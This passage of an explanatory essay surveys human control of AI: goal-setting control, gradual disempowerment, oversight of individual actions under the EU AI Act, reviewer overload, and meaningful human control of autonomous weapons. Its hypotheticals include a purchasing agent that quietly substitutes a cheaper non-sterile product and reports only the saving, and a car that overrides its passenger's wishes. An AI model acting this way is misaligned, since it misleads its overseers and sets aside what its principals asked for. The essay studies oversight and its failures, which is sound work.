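A group can be in control of one goal and not of another. Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), which is "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably reach it, and "no" otherwise. A group is in control of g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. A hospital with a basement full of gloves is in control of the goal "gloves on the wards on Monday", but it may well not be in control of the goal "every box at the lowest available price".

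The level at which we assess control therefore matters. A shepherd controls the herd without directing each sheep. When the Titanic sank, the captain lost control of the ship and died, while some survivors lost their luggage and arrived later than planned but still reached America. In the hospital, the buyers may lose control over the choice of suppliers in the same month that the director gains control over her budget.

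People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and the company cut back its hiring. The assistant handled routine questions quickly but unusual ones badly, and Klarna's chief executive later admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. In Chin and colleagues' view, Klarna had too little capacity to reach its own goals, even though the chatbot had not taken control.

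Under this account, loss of control is very ordinary. Chin and colleagues accept this drawback and list missed trains and lost elections as examples. Their definition also counts people as in control when they cannot direct the AI systems operating around them, provided that they still get what they care about. This is reasonable for a purchasing agent, because the hospital can refill its basement by other means. It is less reassuring for a very powerful system with goals of its own, because people would get what they care about only as long as that was compatible with the system's goals.

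### One order to a self-driving car

Even if everyone agrees on whose goal a system should pursue, the system still has to work out what the goal is. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car would do if a passenger said "Please stop the car!" The table adds an invented hospital example, in which a buyer tells the purchasing agent to cancel an order for gloves.

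| Kind of control | The car | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Cancels at once, although the wards will run out tomorrow |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | Cancels as soon as a replacement order is in place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the person needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | Guesses that the buyer has heard about a faulty batch and orders a different brand |
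| Delegated | Waits for no order and drives to the gym, because it believes a workout would do the person good | Waits for no order and buys fewer gloves, because it believes staff should wash their hands more |

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of arguments about what AI cannot do, describes kinds of control that build on one another. Under implicit control, the system applies common sense to the literal order. Under aligned control, it also guesses the intention behind the order. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the person in the long term.

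The car under explicit control is the most obedient and the most dangerous. Under implicit control it stops a few seconds later but much more safely, a trade nearly any passenger would accept. Moving from implicit to aligned control is riskier. If the car is right that the passenger wants a restroom, she is better off at the rest stop than on the shoulder. But if she is having a heart attack, or has seen smoke coming from the engine, driving on to the rest stop is worse than pulling over. The car's safety now depends on how well it understands her. Under delegated control she gives no orders, so the outcome depends entirely on the car's judgement.

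Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. If people are in control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI is in control, people are not. The car example does not support such a strong conclusion, since under implicit control the car is both fairly safe and fairly obedient. But Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with an AI system that keeps improving itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and he holds that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. If he is right about that, being fairly safe and fairly obedient is not good enough, but his conclusion then depends mostly on the claim about survival and little on the four kinds of control.

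Delegated control may not be human control at all. Yampolskiy himself says that the AI is in control in this case. *Impossibility Results in AI* defines control over a system as the ability to influence it so as to reach the states one desires, and the passenger on her way to the gym hasn't influenced anything. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats full delegation as a loss of control, but it sets aside both explicit and delegated control and uses the term for failures of the two kinds in between.

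The passenger may still have control, because she may have bought the car precisely so that something would make her go to the gym. If she can tell it tomorrow to stop, and it will, she has given up control of her afternoons but still sets the goal at a higher level. If she can't call it off, she is in the same position as the user in Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, who got a good outcome without having control. It also matters what the car bases its decisions on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* describes a delegated system as acting on what it believes people would approve of, so such a car would at least have to predict the passenger's opinion, whereas a car that acts on its own view of her health doesn't need her approval even in theory.

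### Whose goals count

Where the car stops matters to the people driving behind it as well as to the passenger. Yampolskiy points out that if any random user can control an AI system, "you are not controlling it". People also want different things from the hospital's agent. One of the buyers may want it to use her brother-in-law's company. The vendor wants the hospital to renew its contract, the developer of the underlying model wants to avoid a scandal, and the government wants the agent to follow procurement law. The patients, who have never used the agent, want clean dressings. The agent would be under human control whichever of them it obeyed.

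Users, developers, governments and the public each have a good claim to set an AI's goals, but each also has a weakness. Users know what they need and have to live with the results, but some of them want to do harm. Developers can block harmful uses for everyone at once, but they have commercial interests and nobody elected them. Governments have legal authority and can protect people who are not users, but they can abuse that authority. The public has the best claim, but it has no simple way to give an instruction. A sensible arrangement would probably let users choose the goals within limits, much as a chauffeur's passenger chooses the destination and the law sets the speed limit. People would still disagree about who should set the limits for AI and how tight they should be.

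In practice, different people usually hold different parts of control. Nyholm lists five aspects of it: whether something follows a person's values, wishes or instructions, and whether that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. At the hospital, the director gives the instructions, the developer understands the model best, a buyer watches the orders and the vendor makes the updates. All of them have some control, but none could change the goal alone.

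One group's control can also grow at another's expense. Chin and colleagues describe voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own. A government can work against this, for example by restricting speech, and they cite concerns that AI could help it do so. A state could then control its AI systems very well while its citizens had less control over the state.

Even humanity as a whole sometimes sets a goal and reaches it. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. People noticed the damage, agreed to ban the chemicals that caused it and carried out the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering.

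Another difficulty is that AI systems can change what people want. In a 2023 field experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, Gauthier and colleagues studied about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift lasted after they switched back. A system can cause this kind of change without disobeying anyone. If control only means that a system pursues people's goals, a system could meet that condition by giving people goals that are easier to achieve. People therefore need some protection for how they form their goals, as well as the power to set them.

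### Losing a say when every system obeys

The losses of control described so far each involve a particular AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society even if AI systems never coordinated to seize power. It distinguishes the explicit influence people have today, such as voting, striking and boycotting, from the implicit influence they have because economies and states cannot run without them. Consumer spending in the United States is steady at around 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Companies make things that people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work.

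If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies will no longer need people in this way. Suppose the hospital replaces a buyer with its purchasing agent. The agent obeys the director perfectly, but the buyer loses her wages, local shops lose some of her spending, the state loses her income tax, and she can no longer go on strike. One such case makes little difference, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, firms that insisted on strict human oversight would probably lose out to competitors that did not, so most employers would end up replacing people too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to use politics to protect their place in the economy.

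Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have less and less say in what the economy does. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because growth would look healthy, but it would still be a loss of control in the goal-setting sense, since the economy would serve fewer and fewer human goals.

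Switching off or correcting a single AI system would not fix gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this process as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than by any single agent or event. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it. They also acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

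Their argument is a forecast based on incentives, and it depends heavily on AI being able to replace people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for important work, people would keep some of their bargaining power. A temporary interruption would only postpone the problem, though. The forecast also assumes that people who lose economic importance will lose political power. Norway is some evidence against this, because its government gets a great deal of money from oil and still answers to its voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and the rest of its economy still needs workers.

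### Whether control over another agent is good

Nyholm thinks that whether control is good depends on who is controlling whom or what, whereas most people who worry about losing control of AI assume that having it would be good. Self-control is admirable and perhaps good in itself, but controlling another person is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. He therefore asks whether control over AI is more like self-control or more like controlling another person.

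Control over much of today's AI may be a form of self-control. Nyholm suggests that when an organisation uses an AI system to pursue its own goals, the system can be an extension of the organisation's own agency. The hospital's control over its purchasing agent would then be something like a person's control over their own conduct. Losing control of the agent would be a failure of self-discipline, which he compares to drinking too much and then losing control of a car.

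Humanlike robots are a harder case. Nyholm thinks that not controlling them could be dangerous, but that controlling them would be distasteful. Although he doubts that robots will ever really be persons, he thinks a robot that looks and behaves like a person can represent one, so complete control over it would represent complete control over a person. He discusses the Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk presented in 2021 as friendly, slow enough to outrun and weak enough to overpower. Nyholm recommends avoiding a human form for robots unless there is a strong reason for it, or else making it clear that controlling real people is wrong.

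According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Vacek argues that complete control is the wrong thing to discuss, because nobody can have it over a complex AI system or a person, and nobody should want it. Considerable control over other people is often harmless or even a duty. Parents, teachers and employers all have it, within the limits of their roles. An employer may check that an accountant has done her work properly, but should not interfere with her religion. People could have similarly limited authority over a humanlike robot.

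Vacek is right that the dilemma becomes much less severe once control has limits, but none of these comparisons quite covers setting an AI system's goals. An employee already has her own goals and can resign, and parents control their children partly so that the children can later choose for themselves. Developers who use motivation selection decide what the AI will want in the first place. If an AI system were a person, this would be the most troubling part of controlling it, and light supervision afterwards would not make up for it. If Nyholm is right that robots are unlikely to be persons, the remaining worry is about what controlling them represents, and that worry hardly applies to a program that buys gloves.

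## Control as oversight of individual actions

Setting an AI system's goal still leaves the system to decide how to reach it. On a stricter view of control, a person should approve each decision that matters, or at least watch it and be able to block it. Organisations applied such checks to their staff long before they had AI. A hospital might require a second signature on any large payment and have a clerk review every invoice from a new supplier.

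The best argument for overseeing individual actions is that it can stop a mistake before it does any harm, whereas a shutdown limits the damage once somebody has noticed it and a correction makes a repeat less likely. For example, a buyer can reject an AI purchasing agent's order for dressings that expire in three weeks. She needs to know about dressings, which is easier than knowing how the model works. She may also know things that the agent doesn't, such as that the supplier's drivers are about to strike.

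The other argument is that a specific person is accountable for each decision. If a bad batch of dressings infects a patient, the family can find out who approved the order and ask her why. Knowing this gives her a reason to check orders before approving them. Managers who had only set the agent's goal could deny responsibility by saying they had asked for clean dressings.

Both arguments assume that the person really examines the decision and can change it.

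### Gates and switches

In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between people and computers. In the version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. It reports only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores people.

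*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the move from level 5 to level 6, though only one of the scale's nine steps, changes the person's role. At level 5 the process cannot produce a decision without her, whereas at level 6 the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them.

People usually call these roles "in the loop" and "on the loop", and one person can have both in the same system. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, although somebody could adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

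Baum and Laux point out that a gate, which requires human approval before each action, may provide no real oversight. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A hospital buyer who clicks "approve" on every order without thinking doesn't meet this definition, even though no order can go out without her click. A colleague who is free to ignore most orders but can recognize problems and step in may protect the hospital better.

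The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many people read as requiring a person to approve each decision. An employer could meet that wording by having a clerk click "reject" on each job application that software had marked as unsuitable, and the applicants would be no better off. The EU's Court of Justice made this kind of evasion harder when it held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

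Baum and Laux say that acting as a gate is, by definition, never oversight. This seems to be a point about vocabulary. A buyer who has twenty orders a day and time to telephone someone about each will stop bad orders whether we call her a gate or an overseer, and they accept that one person can be both. Their practical worry about such a person is more useful. If the hospital also judges her by how quickly the orders go out, she has a reason not to check them too closely. They suggest having someone at another level of the organisation, who doesn't process orders, review the overall pattern.

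An overseer can also lose her independence by learning too much from the system, which makes her review less useful as a second check. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive care doctor who works for years with software that warns of deteriorating patients. Eventually the doctor sees danger largely in the software's terms, even when overriding it.

### Preventing failures and finding them afterwards

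*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a different distinction, between control and oversight. It defines control as operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them. At the hospital, a spending limit and a blocked payment would be control, while a monthly audit and a supplier's right to appeal against a rejected bid would be oversight.

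In one account, oversight can be active or passive. In active oversight, people are involved throughout, for example by watching a screen of outgoing orders. In passive oversight, they read the logs later or wait for an alert. Neither prevents anything unless it leads to control, so the person watching the screen needs a way to cancel an order.

Passive oversight can still be useful. A bank that discovers a fraud the next day can often reverse the payment. When nobody can undo the harm, a review can keep it from happening again, warn other firms, and make managers more careful because they know someone will check.

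The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One could call this a machine with a person overseeing it, or a single system that includes a person exercising control. They leave the choice to management, but want management to record which it is and what the inspector is there to catch.

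Setting limits in advance works only if people know the system and the situations it will meet. Relying on judgement in the moment requires a person to understand what is happening and react before the harm occurs, which is impossible for something as fast as a car's fuel injection. Even with enough time, the person may not understand the action. Manheim and Homewood point out that when a language model changes code in a complex program, even the program's developers often don't understand what the change will do.

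An organisation could claim to comply with a rule that demands "human oversight" by reading the logs once a month, which would prevent nothing during that month. Lawmakers who want people to prevent failures need to require control as Manheim and Homewood define it, and specify which failures. Manheim and Homewood also think that whoever builds or deploys a system should have to show that the method suits the risk, by documenting which risks it addresses, when it operates, what the people involved do, what must be true for it to work, how it could fail and when someone will review it. Saying that there is a human in the loop doesn't count. Existing methods may all be inadequate for some systems, so a developer could be unable to comply honestly, and people would have to decide on other grounds whether to deploy such a system at all.

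The word "oversight" is therefore ambiguous on its own. Manheim and Homewood would classify the buyer's approval of every order as a form of human control, though possibly a worthless one, while Baum and Laux would say she isn't overseeing anything until she uses her judgement.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal demand for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital's purchasing agent probably wouldn't count, but software that ranked its job applicants would. The article, whose text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs:

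- Paragraph 1: providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
- Paragraph 2: the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that someone could reasonably foresee.
- Paragraph 3: the measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both.
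- Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:
  - (a) understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
  - (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
  - (c) interpret its output correctly;
  - (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
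  - (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
- Paragraph 5: if a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, identifies somebody, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

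Only paragraph 5 requires human approval before a decision takes effect. Elsewhere the article requires that people be able to step in, but not that they review every decision. An employer could comply by having a recruiter read only a fraction of the software's rankings, if that was enough for the risk. The stop function must also leave the system in a safe state, so cutting the power may not be enough. This fits Carey and Everitt's concern about suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network.

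The oddest clause requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias, but an inspector can hardly check what a recruiter is aware of. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, discuss how hard the requirement would be to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how long the recruiter has for each application. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

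These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported. The date for these systems is now 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

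### How well people oversee machines

Researchers have doubted for decades that people make good overseers. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, traces this doubt to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, a job they do badly. Operators also get out of practice, while the only cases left to them are the difficult ones.

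In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested this with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had none. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were working properly.

In a 2022 review, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. In practice they acted as rubber stamps, and the policies gave agencies a false sense of security about faulty tools. The review predates today's AI agents and doesn't cover them, but agents take many more actions than the algorithms Green considered, which is unlikely to make oversight easier.

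The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more recent experiment that helps to explain why people let errors through. In this randomised study, 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort is the greater concern for the hospital, because approving an order takes one click and rejecting it means finding another supplier. But hospital purchasing is very different from annotation, and the report notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A buyer who has to explain her decisions to the board may do better than the participants did.

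Overseers can also make things worse by interfering. People who overestimate their own skill tend to reject good advice from a machine, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research agents. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can introduce errors and biases. They therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The most demanding standard they describe is that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

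Some design changes help. A 2021 experiment cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* found that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, but that they like and trust other designs more. A hospital that chose its software based on its buyers' preferences might well end up with the version that made them less careful.

It is also hard to tell from approval records alone whether oversight is working. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that if a system records only whether the reviewer accepted or rejected something, careful approvals look the same as careless ones. The hospital could find out by adding a few bad orders to the queue and counting how many the buyer caught. This test would also make the second argument for oversight fairer to her. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for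 preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Her name on an approval form shows whom to blame, but blaming her is unjust if nobody in her position could have caught the error.

### One reviewer and 6,000 actions

Suppose the hospital lets its agent buy for a whole group of hospitals. The agent now takes 6,000 actions a day, including orders, payments and messages to suppliers. One reviewer has six hours a day to check them, or 3.6 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do 120 a day, or 2%. Checking every action properly would take 50 reviewers.

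Suppose also that 30 of the 6,000 actions are harmful. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure when nothing better exists. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, detection is the share of those that she recognises as harmful, and remediation is the share of recognised ones that she can still stop or undo. All the numbers in the table are invented.

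| Arrangement | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Harmful actions stopped or undone, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviewers check everything properly | 100% | 90% | 100% | 27 |
| One reviewer approves everything at 3.6 seconds each | 100% | 5% | 100% | 1.5 |
| One reviewer checks a random 120 the next day | 2% | 90% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Software picks 120 risky actions and holds them for her | 70% | 90% | 100% | 19 |
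| The same, but the software misses most harmful actions | 20% | 90% | 100% | 5 |

A reviewer who approves everything has a perfect record on paper, because a person looked at every action before it took effect. Her name is on all of them, including the 28 or so harmful ones. Only one action in 200 should be refused, so she would typically click "approve" for 12 minutes between harmful actions. It is hard to see how anyone could stay alert through that, and 5% may be generous.

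Holding back only the risky actions works much better than holding back all of them, but it then matters a great deal whether those actions wait for approval (a gate) or go ahead unless someone vetoes them in time (a switch). Suppose 120 risky actions arrive at nine in the morning and the reviewer needs three minutes for each. If they all need her approval, the last one waits six hours. If she has half an hour to veto them, she gets through ten and the other 110 go ahead unchecked. People complain about delays at once but may never notice the errors that an overloaded switch lets through, so her managers will be tempted to turn the gate into a switch or ask her to review faster.

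### Reviewing fewer actions

Random sampling prevents very little harm, as the table shows, but it measures how well the agent is doing. In a month of 20 working days, the reviewer would check 2,400 actions and find about 11 harmful ones. If the agent's error rate doubled, she would find about 22, and someone could retrain the agent or take away some of its permissions. Because the choice is random, the agent can't learn which actions will go unchecked. Sampling suits mistakes that are frequent, small and reversible. A single disastrous action, such as emptying the hospital's bank account, has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, and reviewing it the next day would be too late anyway.

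Escalating only the risky actions uses the reviewer's time much better, but something then has to identify those actions correctly. Simple rules can catch the obvious cases, such as payments above a certain sum or to a new account. Choices that look routine are harder to catch. An agent might decide that "sterile" in the hospital's instructions covers a cheaper product, and mention only the saving in its report. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent didn't bring to the user's attention, and locate the evidence for them. Locating the evidence matters almost as much as flagging the choice. If the monitor presented the product's certificate along with its warning, a check might take one minute instead of three, and the same reviewer could do 360 a day.

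The third reply is to do most of the overseeing before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she would have no reason to use the secretary. If she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss the reply that revealed a colleague's unpublished results. So she writes what the paper calls a "normative agenda", a set of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation. The secretary works within it and hands over to her when an escalation condition applies. Afterwards she reads the logs and the secretary's reasons for its choices, and improves the agenda.

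The idea draws heavily on Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum and colleagues argue that monitoring breaks down with AI agents, so the supervisor has to put more of her effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Managers already delegate to people in this way, but they can rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge. A new buyer arrives knowing that patients matter more than a discount, and her manager can ask whether she understands why. Baum and colleagues think that a supervisor can't rely on either shared knowledge or such questions with an AI agent, so the agenda has to spell such things out.

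An agenda may fail because its author leaves something out, the instructions don't express what she meant, the agent doesn't follow them, or she misses the breach when she reads the logs. Control through an agenda may also not be the same kind of control, since it mostly resembles goal-setting with a few tripwires, and nobody approves or watches most of the individual actions. Baum and Laux distinguish it from ordinary design by requiring that the person can inspect what the system does and revise the limits while it is in use. A hospital that wrote its agent's rules once and could not change them would have designed the agent without overseeing it.

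Planning ahead does preserve one of the two original arguments. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. The head of the research group would owe her colleague an explanation for the leaked results even though she had never seen the message. For irreversible actions, she would do better to make the secretary wait for her approval.

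## "Meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons

The debate over human control of individual actions has been most intense for weapons, because killing is irreversible. Since 2014, diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss what a person must know, decide and be able to stop when a machine applies force. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate. It combines parts of the other senses of control with a requirement that someone be accountable for the result.

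### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what the weapon does, not what it looks like. A drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires from a distance is not autonomous, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

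Some of these weapons are decades old. Many warships carry guns with an automatic mode, in which a radar finds an incoming object, a computer compares its speed and heading with stored criteria, and the gun fires if they match. In a 2015 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this general kind. A newer type is the loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find something that matches a stored description, or "target profile", such as the signal of an enemy radar.

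Software can also steer such an aircraft or keep it from hitting trees, and few people object to that. The dispute is about the weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting a target and engaging (attacking) it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft under negotiation in Geneva by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, adds identifying the target. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Some delegations feared that adding "identify" would narrow the definition, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The draft therefore specifies that a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

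The line between autonomous and other weapons is hard to draw because every weapon user decides something in advance. On the last day of the group's work in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. By this distinction, a weapon sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley is autonomous, while one sent against a column of tanks that an officer has already identified may not be.

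### Article 36 and control over individual attacks

In March 2013 the UK government assured Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British NGO, asked what that control would consist of and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase that became widely used.

In Article 36's April 2016 background paper *Key elements of meaningful human control*, managing partner Richard Moyes derives the demand from two premises. First, most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Second, a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts her to, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. He concludes that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial.

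The words "individual attacks" come from the law of war, or international humanitarian law. Moyes argues that this law binds people and that machines cannot apply it. A weapon that strikes heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is only running a process whose results a commander has predicted. For each "attack", the law also requires whoever plans or decides on it to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage at the time, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Moyes concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a person judging each of them.

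However, an attack can include several strikes on several objects, and the law doesn't specify how many. If an army sent a hundred loitering munitions over a province for a week and called this one attack, a single legal judgement would cover all of it. Moyes is most worried about the term "attack" being stretched in this way. He concedes that existing law doesn't straightforwardly impose a narrow limit on what an autonomous weapon may do, so he wants states to recognise a requirement of meaningful control explicitly. His argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at recognising targets, so a state could not answer it by showing that its weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

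The paper lists four key elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds in expected ways, seldom fails, fails without causing outcomes that people should avoid, and is understandable to the people who use it.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, about the weapon (including what else might match its target profile), and about the place where it will operate.
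- A person judges and acts in time, and there is a potential for timely intervention afterwards.
- A framework of accountability covers the commander, the people who produce and maintain the weapon, and those who supply the information.

The second and third elements become harder to satisfy as a weapon operates for longer and over a larger area. Suppose, for illustration, that six civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of a district. If a loitering munition searches one square kilometre for 20 minutes, about two vehicles will arrive that the commander could not have seen when she launched it. If it searches 100 square kilometres for a day, 14,400 will. Moyes notes that the environment matters too, so a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. But when environments are equally complex, control decreases as the area and duration increase.

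### Why "meaningful"

An obvious objection to the phrase is that "meaningful" is vague. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the same meeting, the political scientist Heather Roff and Moyes accept that the word is undefined. They treat it mainly as a sign that governments still have to define the concept together, and they often write only "human control". Moyes says "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would need just as much defining, and prefers "meaningful" partly because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical.

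Roff and Moyes list several questions they want negotiators to settle. Does control apply to the technology itself or to the wider situation in which people use it? How much control can designers build into a weapon in advance? Should current military practice, which already falls short of full control, set the standard for the future? Is there a threshold that a weapon either meets or doesn't? They expect the answers to be political, because states will choose the formulations that suit their interests.

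Leaving a word undefined so that negotiators can define it is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but it also lets everyone support the phrase without agreeing on what it means.

### Attempts to define it

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Horowitz and Scharre, was an early attempt to define the term. They wanted a definition that ordinary weapons could meet, since people have long used bombs and shells that they could not direct after release. Their definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Operators must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must also ensure effective control over its use. These requirements resemble Article 36's list, but they do not explicitly include the ability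 to intervene after launch. A commander who understood her loitering munition and the area where she used it could therefore have meaningful control over it even if she could not call it back.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single standard of human control suits every weapon. In their view, control has to prevent malfunctions from turning into attacks on civilians, keep somebody legally responsible, and ensure that decisions about people's lives remain with moral agents, who can appreciate what they are deciding. How much control these purposes require depends on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works.

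Amoroso and Tamburrini use a five-step scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Like Sheridan and Verplank's longer scale, it runs from a person choosing the target, through approval and veto, to no human involvement. They want the levels with the most human involvement to be the default, with less allowed only for agreed exceptions, such as a defensive system that shoots down incoming projectiles. A veto might be enough there because the targets are objects and a person has only seconds to act. The weakness of this approach is that states would have to agree on the exceptions, and each would probably want one for a weapon it already owns.

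In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik combines earlier proposals into five elements intended for military use: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering means matching a weapon and its settings to a target, and context control means limiting where and for how long the weapon operates. A commander with a loitering munition would learn what it can and can't recognise, choose a suitable warhead, confine it to a few square kilometres for twenty minutes, estimate what it would hit, and answer for the result. She would do most of this before launch. If her estimate was poor, she could shorten the time or shrink the area until it improved, so the elements work as a procedure as well as a test.

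The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask a more basic question, which is what it means for a machine's behaviour to be under a person's control at all. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they start from a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control their actions if the actions come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions for a system, by which they mean the machine together with the people and institutions around it:

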